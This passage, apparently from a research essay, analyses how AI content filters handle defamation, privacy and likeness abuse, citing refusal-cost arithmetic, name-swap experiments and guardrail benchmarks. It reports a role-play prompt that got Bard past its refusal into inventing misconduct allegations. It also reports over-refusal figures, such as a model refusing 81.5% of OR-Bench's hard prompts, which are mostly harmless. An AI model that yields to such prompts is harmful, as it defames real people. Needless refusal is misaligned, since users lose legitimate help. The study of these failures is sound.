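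| Policy | Missed abuses | Wrong refusals | Total errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all | 100 | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Refuse all | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Refuse half at random | 50 | 450 | 500 | 1,450 |
| Check consent | 10 | 45 | 55 | 245 |

Refusing everyone does less than half as much harm as allowing everyone, although it makes nine times as many errors. Given the harm assigned to each kind of error, refusing everyone does less harm whenever more than 1 in 21 requests is abusive.

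The consent check makes 55 errors, fewer than the minimum of 100 for a content-only filter, because it uses a fact from outside the content. Compared with refusing everyone, it avoids harm equal to 655 wrong refusals. It is worth running if the burden of each check, in money, delay and intrusion on users' privacy, is less than about two-thirds that of a wrong refusal. Even with no such burden, a check that still wrongly stopped 5% of harmless requests would have to catch at least 58 of the 100 abuses to do better than refusing everyone.

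The weights are a value judgment. If a wrong refusal counted as 3 instead of 1, refusing everyone would give a weighted error total of 2,700, which is higher than the total for allowing everyone. A company that hears from frustrated customers, but rarely from the people in their photographs, may be tempted to set the weights that way.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses similar reasoning. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose its response as a policy for all of them. It accepts that Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. By the calculation above, declining at one in 1,000 makes sense only if the harm is at least 999 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Anthropic's main example is a question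 about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas, where the user's intent is unknown. The arithmetic is the same when the unknown fact is whether a third person has agreed.

### If the name is part of the content

One objection is that names are part of the content because anyone can read them. The filter in the first example ignored the names in the accusations, and a better filter would use them. If each name refers to only one person, each accusation is either true or false, so h(c) is always 0 or 1 and the bound falls to zero.

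This objection is mathematically correct, but a bound of zero shows only that a perfect rule exists, which doesn't mean anyone can find it. For the accusations, the rule would amount to a list of who has stolen what. Training a filter on accusations against other people does not give it the information to determine whether the neighbour has stolen anything.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a general version of this point. In Young's construction, a hidden coin toss determines the answer to a question. All the training examples come from a setting where the labels don't depend on the toss, so even a million of them leave the odds at 50–50. A single observation from the setting where the toss does matter settles the question. Young concludes that some uncertainty is pure chance, some disappears with more data of the same kind, and some disappears only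 with data from a different source. Uncertainty about whether the neighbour took the money is of the third kind. The shop's camera might show what she did, but thousands of labelled accusations show at most how often such accusations are false.

Young also considers training data in which a small share of examples come from the informative setting. The number of examples needed is then inversely proportional to that share. If one example in a million is informative, a few thousand examples are almost useless.

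Giving a classifier more facts about each case can remove errors that would remain however many cases it learned from. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example in which two classes overlap on one measurement but separate completely when a second is added. An error is therefore unavoidable only relative to the information the classifier receives. More information cannot raise the lowest possible error rate on average, because a rule can always ignore it, but it can make a particular case less certain. In an example from *JUCAL* (2026), a sale looks almost impossible until one learns that the property is a Park Avenue penthouse, which moves the probability closer to one half. Names can have the same effect. An accusation against "a shop assistant" identifies nobody and is very unlikely to be defamatory, but adding a neighbour's name makes that less certain.

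Identical content can be harmful in one case and harmless in another, even when it includes a name. "Harold Newstead, thirty, of Camberwell" described both a bigamist and an innocent hairdresser. A woman and her former partner might use the same words to request an edit to a photograph of her.

### Facts that a model can recall or look up

Three kinds of facts are missing from the content: those a model can recall about a famous person, those it could look up, and those that no inspection of the request would reveal.

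Model recall works well for very famous people. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested three commercial models on 995 people with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages, and the models recognised 93% to 99% of them. A guard model with similar recall could often detect that a lurid claim about a film star contradicts the public record.

Models recognise accomplished people much less often than famous ones. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 4,685 people, software tools and other entities. They gave each person's role and field as a hint, and counted a person as recognised only if the model stated a specific, correct fact that the hint did not give away. All 36 models recognised the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. On average, the models recognised 40% of working researchers and 12% of gold medallists at the International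 Mathematical Olympiad. The neighbour would presumably score close to zero. These figures overstate how well the models could check an accusation, because one correct fact about a person counts as recognition, and that fact may have no bearing on the accusation.

Even celebrities appear in training data at different rates. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports a search for the names of well-known living people in CommonPool, a large collection of images and captions from the web. Donald Trump's name appeared more than twice as often as any other.

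A model that lacks facts about someone may invent them. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, report that ChatGPT 3.5 generated a false claim that a court had found Lemley liable for misappropriating trade secrets. They suggest that the model linked him to the offence because he had written academic articles about trade secrets. GPT-4 did not make this accusation, so a better model can remove such errors. A filter cannot identify a false accusation by its style. Henderson and colleagues note that false reports of crimes can include the same details as real ones, down to invented quotations from reputable newspapers.

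Memory can also mislead a model when a text is about an unknown person who shares a famous person's name. When the text did not mention the unknown person's occupation, one of Wang and Song's models sometimes gave the famous person's occupation.

Court judgments, company registers and news reports contain many facts that a system could look up. A search could confirm that the florist's address belongs to a shop. It would be less likely to show that the woman is hiding from a stalker, since no public register lists people in hiding, and such a register would help the stalker find her.

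A search also has to find the right person. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), an AI agent checked whether pairs of names, an original and an English version, referred to the same person or place. It mostly declined to judge obscure names and names shared by several people or places, because the information provided was not enough to link them reliably. Declining was sensible, but a filter that can't tell who an output is about still has to decide what to do with it.

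A system can find the right source and still misread it. Henderson and colleagues describe a Google search for what to do when someone has a seizure, in which Google displayed a website's list of things not to do as if it were the advice. A similar mistake with a court report could lead a system to report an acquittal as a conviction. More capable models can make fewer mistakes of this kind.

### Facts that no inspection of the request reveals

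Consent is the clearest example. A user can claim that the woman in a photograph agreed to the edit, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude typically cannot verify what users say about themselves. Anthropic reasonably argues that a user who lies to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for the harm, but this doesn't protect the woman. Services that check consent or identity must get that information from outside the request.

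A new allegation can be equally hard to verify. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot to help write a public post saying that a named surgeon operated while drunk. The post would give patients a warning they need if the allegation is true, and defame the surgeon if it is false. Nobody has investigated yet, so a search would find nothing either way. A rule that blocked every allegation without a published source would stop people from being the first to report wrongdoing.

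Sometimes a generated image becomes harmful only when someone later adds text, which the image generator's filter had no access to when it ran. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (Guan, Arosemena and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated picture of a crowded street in which nobody is identifiable. It becomes a threat when someone posts it with the caption "I know your address". Similarly, an innocuous portrait can become harassment once someone adds a false claim about the person in it.

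The platform where the picture appears can examine the picture and its text together. Guan and colleagues trained a classifier on pairs of images and texts, and it scored 0.99 on a measure of how reliably it ranked harmful pairs above harmless ones, where 1 is perfect. A later check can therefore catch a threat visible in the pair, but not a false caption calling the man in the portrait a thief if a true caption would use the same words.

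Better models can remove errors that come from misreading the available content. For instance, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found a largely automated self-harm label on posts from the social network Bluesky that used images of slavery scars to protest against the erasure of slavery's history. A model that considered the posts' purpose could have avoided this error. Better models can also recall facts about more people, search more thoroughly and notice when a name is ambiguous. But if consenting and non-consenting cases produce the same request, a better model can only bring the error rate closer to the bound, not below it.

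### What refusal training can and cannot learn

Refusal training has the same limit because its examples consist of prompts and answers. The person who labels an example may know that an accusation is false, but the model learns only from the prompt and the refusal paired with it. Suppose a training set contains 100 identical prompts, 30 with refusals because the accusation is false and 70 with ordinary answers. The model that fits these examples best refuses 30% of the time, at random. On these 100 prompts, it would on average answer 21 that it should refuse and refuse 21 that it should answer, for a total of 42 errors. Answering every prompt would produce 30 errors.

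Real training prompts differ in their wording, so a model can learn to refuse because of features that only accompany the harm. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of prompts from a refusal-training set. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open it and retrieve them "legally and securely". An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless requests before refusal training, and all of them after training on the harmful prompts alone. It still refused 71% when ordinary prompts with helpful answers carried 80% of the training weight.

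Xue and colleagues then used the cleaned-up requests, paired with helpful answers, as the harmless part of the training data. The model refused fewer harmless prompts on all five of their tests than when trained with ordinary prompts, but it also complied with somewhat more harmful ones. Like the boundary cases for guard models, this method works only if the harmful and harmless versions differ in wording, and true and false accusations of theft may be worded identically.

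A single word can have a similar effect. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested five words, including "steal" and "shoot", by training a model for each one with refusal statements only on harmful prompts containing that word. Each model then complied less often with harmless requests containing its word, while its compliance with other requests barely changed. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) found that one harm-related word with no role in the request raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points across eight models.

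Names could become cues of the same kind. Most people do not appear in a model's training data at all. Suppose the refused accusations in a training set mostly name politicians and film stars. A model could learn to avoid false claims about real people, or it could learn to refuse whenever a famous name appears near a scandal, because both rules fit the examples. A model that learned the second rule would refuse to summarise a minister's real conviction, yet help to spread an invented one about a neighbour.

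Some models contain an internal signal of whether a name is familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguish people, films, songs and cities the model can recall facts about from those it cannot. With the "unknown" signal strengthened, a small chat model declined almost every question about unfamiliar names, and even one about a well-known basketball player. It declined for lack of information, not for safety, so the study shows that a signal of fame is available to safety training, but not that safety training relies on it. Experiments that change only the name in a request test more directly whether models treat famous people differently.

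A refusal that depends on wording is also easy to get around. In 2023, according to Henderson and colleagues, Google's chatbot Bard declined to answer a plain question about accusations against Peter Henderson. When they began the question with "Be a great private investigator", it produced detailed, false allegations of academic misconduct. They also consider a cruder fix, training a model to say only positive things about people. This is easier than making it accurate, because tone, unlike truth, can be judged from the text alone. However, such a model would hide real harms that historical figures caused.

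Refusal training works better for policies that do not depend on the missing fact. A company can train a model never to undress a real person in a photograph. This policy does not require information about who consented, though some people who want such a picture of themselves lose out. Training can also teach a model to search for a source before it repeats an accusation, or to offer an invented name for a character in a story. The model could help the nurse describe what they saw, and when, in a complaint to the hospital instead of a public post.

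## Experiments that change the name, face or group and keep the rest

A researcher can test whether a model treats two people differently by writing one request with a gap for the name, filling it with different names, and comparing the results. If a model reliably writes a joke about a minister but refuses the same joke about a singer, the name caused the difference, because nothing else in the request changed. The gap can also hold a face or a group, and the results can be images, safety labels or refusals. A model's output is partly random, so a single pair proves little, and researchers repeat the swap across many requests or names.

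The rest of the wording has to stay fixed because it can matter more than the subject does. Kanke (2026), in *DeflectBench*, asked four models to answer 80 claims with fallacies such as personal attacks. Refusal rates varied by only 11 percentage points across the claims, but changing how the request framed the task could move one model's refusal rate by nearly 100 points. A researcher who reworded the request for each politician could easily attribute a difference to the politician when the wording caused it.

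Refusals also need careful counting, because models may refuse for different reasons. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) gave language models a fixed instruction to label people's gender or race from their names. The models left some names unlabelled by declining outright, by answering "Unknown", or by giving a category that the researchers did not score. An outright refusal may come from a safety rule, whereas "Unknown" may be the correct answer. Every rewording of the instruction that reduced refusals also made the labels less accurate, which suggests that the models had been refusing the harder names.

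### Whose faces image models have learned

Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, used name swaps to find out whose faces image generators have learned. They chose 1,269 names from English Wikipedia, ranging from very famous to obscure as measured by page views. They then paired each real name with an invented one, replacing each part with a similarly spelled name that began with the same letter, so "Jodie Foster" became "Jolie Fuster". None of the invented names matched anyone in the list of about 190,000 people that the real names came from.

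The researchers prompted four models (SDXL-Base, SDXL-Turbo, Flux1-Dev and Flux1-Schnell) with "a picture of the person" followed by each name, and generated four pictures per name. Face-recognition software turned each face into a list of numbers, which they used to calculate how similar any two faces were. Identical lists scored 1 and unrelated ones scored about 0.

The first measure is the spread of the four faces. A model that has learned Jodie Foster's face should draw much the same woman four times, while a model that has not learned a face for Jolie Fuster has to invent one each time. The spread, δ, is the average squared distance between each face's list and the average of all four. For four pictures, this equals δ = 0.75 × (1 − c), where c is the average similarity between pairs of faces. Four identical faces give a spread of 0, and four unrelated ones give about 0.75.

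The second measure is how closely a name's face resembles the faces for other names. The researchers averaged the four faces for each name and found the most similar average among all the other names. When a model has not learned a name, it tends to generate a generic face that fits the gender, age and ethnicity the name suggests, and it will generate nearly the same face for some other name it has not learned. A learned face should belong to only one name. Both measures should therefore be low for a learned face.

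Neither measure needs a photograph of the person. The researchers used real photographs only to check the method, by measuring how closely the generated faces resembled the person. Together, the two measures explained 58% of the variation in resemblance for SDXL-Base and between 33% and 44% for the other three models.

The researchers also tested whether the measures could separate real names from invented ones. Each score below is the probability that a randomly chosen real name looks more "learned" than a randomly chosen invented one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1.

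| Model | All names | More famous half | Less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Flux1-Dev | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

With SDXL-Base, the measures correctly classified 90% of the more famous names and their partners as real or invented. Models also differ in which faces they can reproduce. The two SDXL models generated recognisable pictures of the actor Casey Wilson, while the Flux models generated generic faces that did not look like her.

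### Why an obscure name behaves like an invented one

Among the tenth of names with the fewest page views, the separation scores fell to between 0.41 and 0.56, about what guessing would achieve. The models had apparently been trained on too few captioned pictures of these people to learn their faces, so they drew somebody who fitted the real name, just as they did for the invented one.

Web data make this likely. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* searched the web collection CommonPool and found the names of 45,829 well-known living people in only about 113,000 samples, roughly two and a half per person. The developers of the four models may have used other collections, but any large collection from the web will probably contain many pictures of a few people and hardly any of most others. Fame is still only a rough guide to whose face a model has learned. In NAMESAKES, the correlation between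 page views and resemblance ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across models.

This is partly reassuring for private people. Someone who types only the neighbour's name into one of these generators will probably get a stranger's face. But the user can instead upload a photograph of her to an image editor, which works even if her name was not in the model's training data. A stranger's face can also harm her if it appears beside her name. If a fake police photograph is captioned with her name and street, readers who have never met her may believe she was accused of a crime, even if the woman in it looks nothing like her.

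The result also matters for filters that use a list of names. A company can list most of the people whose faces its generator has learned, because most of them are famous, but it cannot list everyone whose photograph a user might upload.

Even the most obscure people in NAMESAKES have Wikipedia pages, so the study does not test private people directly. A private person with hundreds of captioned photographs online might be an exception. The method could help such a person check without providing a photograph, although Alper and colleagues warn against treating the result for any single name as conclusive. It may also work less well for some ethnic groups. When human raters compared real and generated faces, their judgments correlated with the software's at 0.74 for White people, 0.44 for Black people and 0.36 for Asian people.

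### Celebrities, cartoon characters and invented faces

*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues at Sony AI, 2026) tested what image generators refuse to draw, whereas NAMESAKES tests what a model can draw. In March 2026, the team sent 14 generators requests for 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. The plainest request was "A depiction of" followed by the name and a short label, such as an occupation. Three models the researchers ran on their own computers refused nothing. Among the commercial services, Stability AI's models refused about 1% of all requests, while Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused about half.

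On average, the generators refused requests for superheroes and villains most often, and requests for celebrities less often than any other category except logos. Real people therefore received less protection than cartoon characters, who cannot be humiliated. Google's Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 refused superheroes and villains more than three times as often as any other category. The likely reason is that these filters exist largely to avoid copyright claims. Both Amazon models and Runway's Gen-4 Image, however, refused nearly every request that named a celebrity or a character.

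Celebrities were also the hardest to recognise in the pictures the generators produced. In a sample of 56 requests for the actor Daniel Craig, the generators refused 7 and produced a recognisable likeness for 19. For Wonder Woman, they refused 15 and produced a recognisable picture for 40. The counts of recognisable pictures are rough because they come from an automatic detector that was right about only 68% of test images.

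The generators refused the more famous names about 1.2 times as often as the less famous ones, but produced recognisable pictures for them 1.7 times as often. The filters therefore cover more than the most famous names, though even the less famous ones in this test belonged to public figures, known characters and established brands.

The researchers also replaced the names with descriptions of what each person, character or logo looked like. The average refusal rate for these requests was only 7% to 8%, yet 27% to 28% of them produced a recognisable result. Most of the filters evidently relied heavily on the name, so they would also tend to miss a description of the neighbour that left out her name.

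A smaller comparison changed the face and kept the request. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) gave a Google image model photographs of ten public figures, including Elon Musk and Barack Obama, and asked for a new picture of the person smoking a cigar by a pool. The model refused every time, but it always agreed to the same request with AI-generated faces. Agreeing is right for an invented face, but the comparison did not include a photograph of a real private person. If the filter works by recognising public figures, it would presumably not distinguish the student in the bikini picture from an invented face.

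A rule that depends on recognising a celebrity can also block a request that would protect the celebrity's privacy. *VisualErase* (2026) describes asking a GPT-based image service to remove the identifying features from a photograph of Taylor Swift. The service refused, and when the researchers reworded the request as face de-identification, it refused again under its rule on public figures. This is a single case from September 2026, not an experiment, but it clearly shows over-blocking, because the finished picture was not supposed to show Swift.

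### Politicians and private people in text

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, analysed how 14 language models answered the request "Tell me about" followed by a political figure's name. The study covered 2,371 figures, and the models answered in up to six languages. Although the request is harmless, 3.3% of the 156,486 answers were refusals.

Refusal rates depended on where the politician was born. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when the person came from China, and DeepSeek declined to discuss Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often about people born in Russia. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Concern about domestic politics explains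 these patterns better than concern about harm to the person does.

Some of the responses counted as refusals were not really refusals. Sometimes the model replied that it did not know the person. When asked about Michael Collins, Gemini replied that the name belongs to both an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut. The automatic judge classified this as a refusal, although it was a good answer for anyone worried about confusion between namesakes.

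Other studies offer smaller pieces of evidence. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict how favourably voters would see the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election. Claude 3 Haiku refused for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump, although one model and two names are too few to show why. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that GPT-5 was far more likely than GPT-4 to justify a refusal by citing defamation, copyright or classified information. Most of the texts were Wikipedia articles, which the researchers doubted would expose a company to much liability. GPT-5 may have been reacting to text that looked like an accusation, whether or not it was well sourced.

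Before releasing Apertus 1.5, an open language model from Swiss public institutions, its developers tested by hand whether it would make false claims about private people. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, imagined a user who looks up a real person and receives damaging falsehoods. One test used a two-step prompt that assumed a lawsuit that had never happened, to see whether the model would treat the lawsuit as real. Another checked whether the model would give enough correct details to identify a private person while getting the rest of their biography wrong. The developers ran all their manual tests in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian.

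The model almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian, for which it had much less training text. Results varied widely with the language and the person's name. The model usually declined to answer, and when it did answer, it added a disclaimer or gave details that did not reasonably point to a real person. Xu and colleagues give no counts, so readers can't tell how much worse the model did in Serbian or which names caused problems. If the pattern is real, the model could reject an invented lawsuit about the neighbour in German but not in Serbian.

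A high refusal rate is also hard to interpret without a comparison. The smaller of the two released Apertus models refused 81.5% of the prompts in the hard part of OR-Bench, a test made up mostly of harmless requests that look harmful. It had refused only 3.6% of them after the first stage of its chatbot training. Some of the prompts deserve a refusal, but a model this cautious might decline to discuss almost anyone. If the developers had also asked about a well-known politician and an invented person, the results would have shown whether private people got any special protection.

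None of these studies compares how the same model responds to the same damaging request about a famous person and about a private one. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether safety training protects famous people better than everyone else. One obstacle is that researchers would have to generate false accusations about real private people. Using invented people, as *VETO* does, would avoid this but would not show how a model treats real ones. Researchers could solve the problem by recruiting volunteers who agree to the use of their names.

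### Groups, from single words to whole requests

Early toxicity filters often flagged harmless statements such as "I'm gay", because words for some groups appear so often in online abuse. Researchers measured this by inserting different identity terms into the same short phrases. HateCheck, a later set of tests, added sentences that resemble hate speech but are not hateful, such as replies that challenge an insult in similar words. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that HateCheck revealed biases in freely available models across groups including women, disabled people and immigrants.

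XSTest brought a similar approach to chatbots. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) explains that XSTest pairs prompts a model should refuse with similar prompts it should answer. This suits harm that depends on whom the output is about, because a request for a real person's home address may differ from a request for a cartoon character's only in the name.

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five moderation services on harmless texts about nine broad groups. Their main measure is the share of texts about a group that a service wrongly flags, divided by the share it wrongly flags overall, so a ratio of 1 means the group fares no worse than average. On texts typical of generative AI, Anthropic's Claude, given a moderation prompt, wrongly flagged about 8% overall but about 25% of those about men, a ratio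 of roughly 3. For OpenAI's service, the ratio for men was about 5.

These ratios do not show that the word "man" sets off the filters. Most of the texts were plot summaries of films and television programmes, and the summaries about men may contain more violence. When the researchers read a sample of the wrongly flagged texts in this collection, violence was the most common theme for nearly every service.

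One of the seven collections, however, did use true swaps, putting different identity terms in the same phrases. There, OpenAI's service wrongly flagged phrases about LGBT people at 3.6 times its overall rate and phrases about straight people at 1.8 times, but almost never flagged phrases about the other seven groups. OpenAI had trained its classifier on similar templates, such as the "[subject] is selfish" sentences described earlier. The good results for seven groups may therefore reflect only this training, which did not work for sexual orientation. The Claude prompt had a different weakness, wrongly flagging phrases about white people at about five times its overall rate.

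Relying on group names also causes errors in the other direction. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial services and found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to detect hate. They wrongly flagged harmless material about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBT people, and missed hateful material that named no group. The researchers quote a sentence that ties a person's worth to the melanin in their skin, which makes the target clear without using a slur or naming a group.

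Later studies used abusive requests instead of harmless texts. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, adapted 800 abusive requests from an existing dataset so that each could target any of 41 groups, and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. In one example, a model refused to list stereotypes about Mexicans but listed some about the French. Across the three models, refusals were most common for Mexicans among the nationalities, transgender people among the genders and Jews among the religions. They were least common for Americans, Canadians and the French, for men and women, and for Taoists. GPT-4o, however, showed no significant differences by gender.

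Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, varied both who tells a joke and whom it is about. They tested five models with 80 joke requests and 33 identities. For each pair of identities, they measured how much the refusal rate differed when the teller and target swapped places. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model refused the joke in the direction listed than in the reverse.

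| Joke | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy person about poor person | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| White person about Black person | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| American about Yemeni | 46.3 | 23.8 | 28.8 | 35.0 | 5.0 |
| Man about woman | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |

Claude refused 54 more requests for jokes by wealthy people about poor people than for the reverse, out of 80 in each direction, which is a gap of 67.5 points. The way a model refused could also depend on the direction. GPT-4o flatly refused 62.7% of requests for a white person's joke about a Black person. When the roles were reversed, it flatly refused 25% and wrote a different joke in 47.5% of cases.

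Because reversing a pair changes the speaker as well as the target, Kim and colleagues also ran requests that named only the target. Claude refused jokes about bisexual people 20 points more often when the request said that a straight person was telling them, so the gaps in the table do not measure the effect of the target alone. Newer models, which may behave differently, have since replaced most of those in both studies.

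Swapping the group in a prompt can show that a model treats two groups differently, but whether it should is debatable. Khorramrouz and Levy recommend that safety systems judge a request's content and intent instead of relying on which group it names. This is sensible for the prompts they used, because an essay arguing that a nationality is unfit for senior jobs is abusive whether it is about Canadians or Pakistanis. But the harm from other statements does depend on the group. The claim that Jews secretly control the banks is tied to centuries of persecution, unlike the same claim about Taoists. Many people also think that a joke mocking the powerful is less harmful than one mocking the poor. If they are right, some of the gaps in the table are justified.

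Places appear in these studies mostly as people's nationality or country of birth. Xu and colleagues asked Apertus about the status of disputed territories and found little partiality in its answers, but again they report no counts, and they did not test the same claim about several places. A test that changed only the place could set a false report of poisoned tap water in a capital city, a real village and an invented town. A model that blocked the report only for the capital would leave the villagers unprotected.

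### What else changes with the name

Swapping a name can change several kinds of information at once. NAMESAKES compares names like Jodie Foster and Jolie Fuster to study the effect of fame, but the second name is also oddly spelled, and a model might react to that. To check, the paper also compares the invented names with ordinary first names and surnames combined at random. The faces for the invented names were slightly more spread out, at 0.58 against 0.55, so spelling or something related to it does have a small effect. But it cannot explain most of the separation between real and invented names. If odd spelling were enough, even the most obscure real names would have been easy to tell from their misspelled partners, which was not the case.

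Ethnicity is harder to rule out. Changing a few letters can make a name suggest another country, as when "Whitney Blake" became "Whitley Blaže", and the researchers did not control for this. For SDXL-Base, the separation score was 0.96 for Black people's names and 0.77 for Asian people's. The researchers suggest that these accidental changes may have contributed to such differences. The problem would be worse in a study of refusals. If a model refused an accusation against "Emily Clarke" but not one against "Fatima Khan", the cause could be fame, ethnicity, religion or confusion of either name with that of somebody in the training data. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by using many names of each kind and matching them for fame, length and apparent origin.

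Swapping the name, face or group shows whether a model treats people consistently, but not whether its answers are right. A model would treat a neighbour and a film star alike if it repeated every accusation against them or refused to repeat any. To find out which answers are right, researchers need examples already labelled as true or false, harmful or harmless.

Cases are hardest when the words stay the same but the facts change. "Michael Jordan" is the name of both a basketball player and a well-known machine learning researcher, and Alper and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not handle shared names. An experiment on these cases would have to keep the name and change a fact outside the request. For example, researchers could ask a model twice for the same paragraph about the same person, giving it a search tool that returns a conviction in one run and an acquittal in the other.

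## Tests of automatic detection of defamation and abuse of likeness

Several research teams have built collections of labelled examples and measured how often filters agree with the labels. A high score shows that a filter can detect defamation or exposure of private facts only if the labellers had a reliable way to tell which accusations were false and which details were private.

### What the labels mean

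*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), a paper on tricking guard models into flagging harmless inputs, lists the categories of Llama Guard 3 Vision, a version of Meta's guard model that also handles images. The defamation category covers "Verifiably false information injuring reputation", and the privacy category covers "Sensitive nonpublic personal information". As with the Llama Guard definition quoted earlier, the text alone cannot show whether an accusation is false. It also cannot show whether the owner of a phone number has made it public.

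Many developers adapt AILuminate, a list of twelve hazards from the industry consortium MLCommons. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models apply written rules, keeps defamation and privacy separate. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) combines defamation with hate speech because both attack an identifiable target, and privacy with intellectual property because both involve information that should not leak. It merges two hazards when public training data are scarce or when the same features help to detect both.

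Merging categories is practical for a small filter, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. Hate speech is often recognisable from its words, so a filter could score well on the merged category by detecting slurs and still miss every politely worded lie about a private individual.

Human labellers face the same limit as filters if they see only the text. In *Video-SafetyBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models that answer questions about videos, with defamation and privacy among their 13 categories of harm. To choose an automatic judge for the answers, they asked forty people with AI expertise to label 1,132 of them. Each answer's label was decided by a majority of at least three people. Three labellers may agree that an accusation against a stranger is harmful, but their agreement does not make them more likely to know whether it is true.

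Automatic cleaning of the labels can add to the problem. *Shieldstral* (2026), which presents a guard model trained on about 54 million examples, used a language model to check the labels in public datasets and removed examples where the model disagreed with the label. This probably removed many mistakes. But suppose a dataset marks an accusation as harmless because a court convicted the person it names. A checking model that has no record of the conviction may call the accusation defamatory, and the cleaning would then remove one of the few examples whose label depended on a fact outside the text.

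### A German test that leaves out false accusations

The most detailed recent test of defamation detection comes from GermEval, a series of competitions in processing German text. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, tested language models on 3,263 labelled German tweets. About 13% of the tweets were marked as relevant under sections 185 to 187 of the German Criminal Code. Section 185 covers insults, section 186 covers disparaging factual claims made to third parties that cannot be proven true, and section 187 covers such claims when the speaker knows they are false.

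The labels follow a 2019 scheme by Zufall and colleagues that turns the legal assessment into six yes-or-no questions. The labeller answers them from the text of the post alone. Suppose someone posts, "The woman on the till at Brandt's is a worthless piece of filth."

1. Does the post target a living person or a specific group? Yes, it targets the shop assistant. Companies and governments can also count.
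2. Does it disparage the target? Yes, it expresses contempt for her.
3. Is it mainly an opinion, as opposed to a factual claim that a court could test? Yes, no evidence could prove or disprove that she is "filth".
4. Is it an abusive insult, which breaks a taboo and serves only to defame? A labeller who answers yes would stop here and mark the post as relevant. Suppose this labeller finds the wording too mild and answers no.
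5. Does it contribute to a debate of public interest? No. If it did, it would usually be lawful.
6. Is it abusive criticism, meant mainly to offend? Yes, so the post is criminally relevant.

If the post instead says, "The woman on the till at Brandt's stole 200 euros," the first two answers stay the same, but the third changes because theft is a factual claim. The assessment stops there, since a court would need evidence from outside the text to decide whether the claim is true. The competition allowed only two labels, so Gnadt and colleagues labelled undecided cases "not criminally relevant", in the poster's favour. They note that a tool for finding posts that need human review could reasonably do the opposite.

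This test therefore counts false accusations, the usual meaning of "defamation" in English, as negative examples. The scheme sensibly accounts for what a reader can judge from a tweet, but its positive examples are insults.

Identifiability, by contrast, does affect the labels. In the published examples, the post "Krankes Pack!" ("Sick rabble!") is labelled not relevant, while one that calls a named person an idiot is labelled relevant. Readers can usually, but not always, tell from the text whether a post names someone. When the researchers gave the model Gemma-4 26B only the first question, with no worked examples, it often asked for more information instead of answering. Such requests made up nearly all of its 648 unusable replies in that run, about a fifth of the posts. Many of the posts used pronouns such as "they", which do not show whether the target is a specific group. With worked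 examples in the prompt, the model almost always answered yes or no, although the posts were no clearer. Asking for more information was arguably the better response, but the scoring excluded it.

### How well the models did

*Precision* is the share of flagged posts that are labeled relevant. *Recall* is the share of relevant posts that the system flags. The F1 score combines precision, P, and recall, R, as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. Gnadt and colleagues calculated one F1 score for the relevant posts and another for the rest, then averaged the two.

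They tried four open models with 28 kinds of prompt each. The table gives the best result for each model and the result for a version of the smallest model that they trained further on the labelled posts. The last row is a baseline that uses no language model. It finds the training post with the most similar words and copies its label. The three columns on the right convert the published precision and recall into counts for 1,000 posts, of which 130 are relevant.

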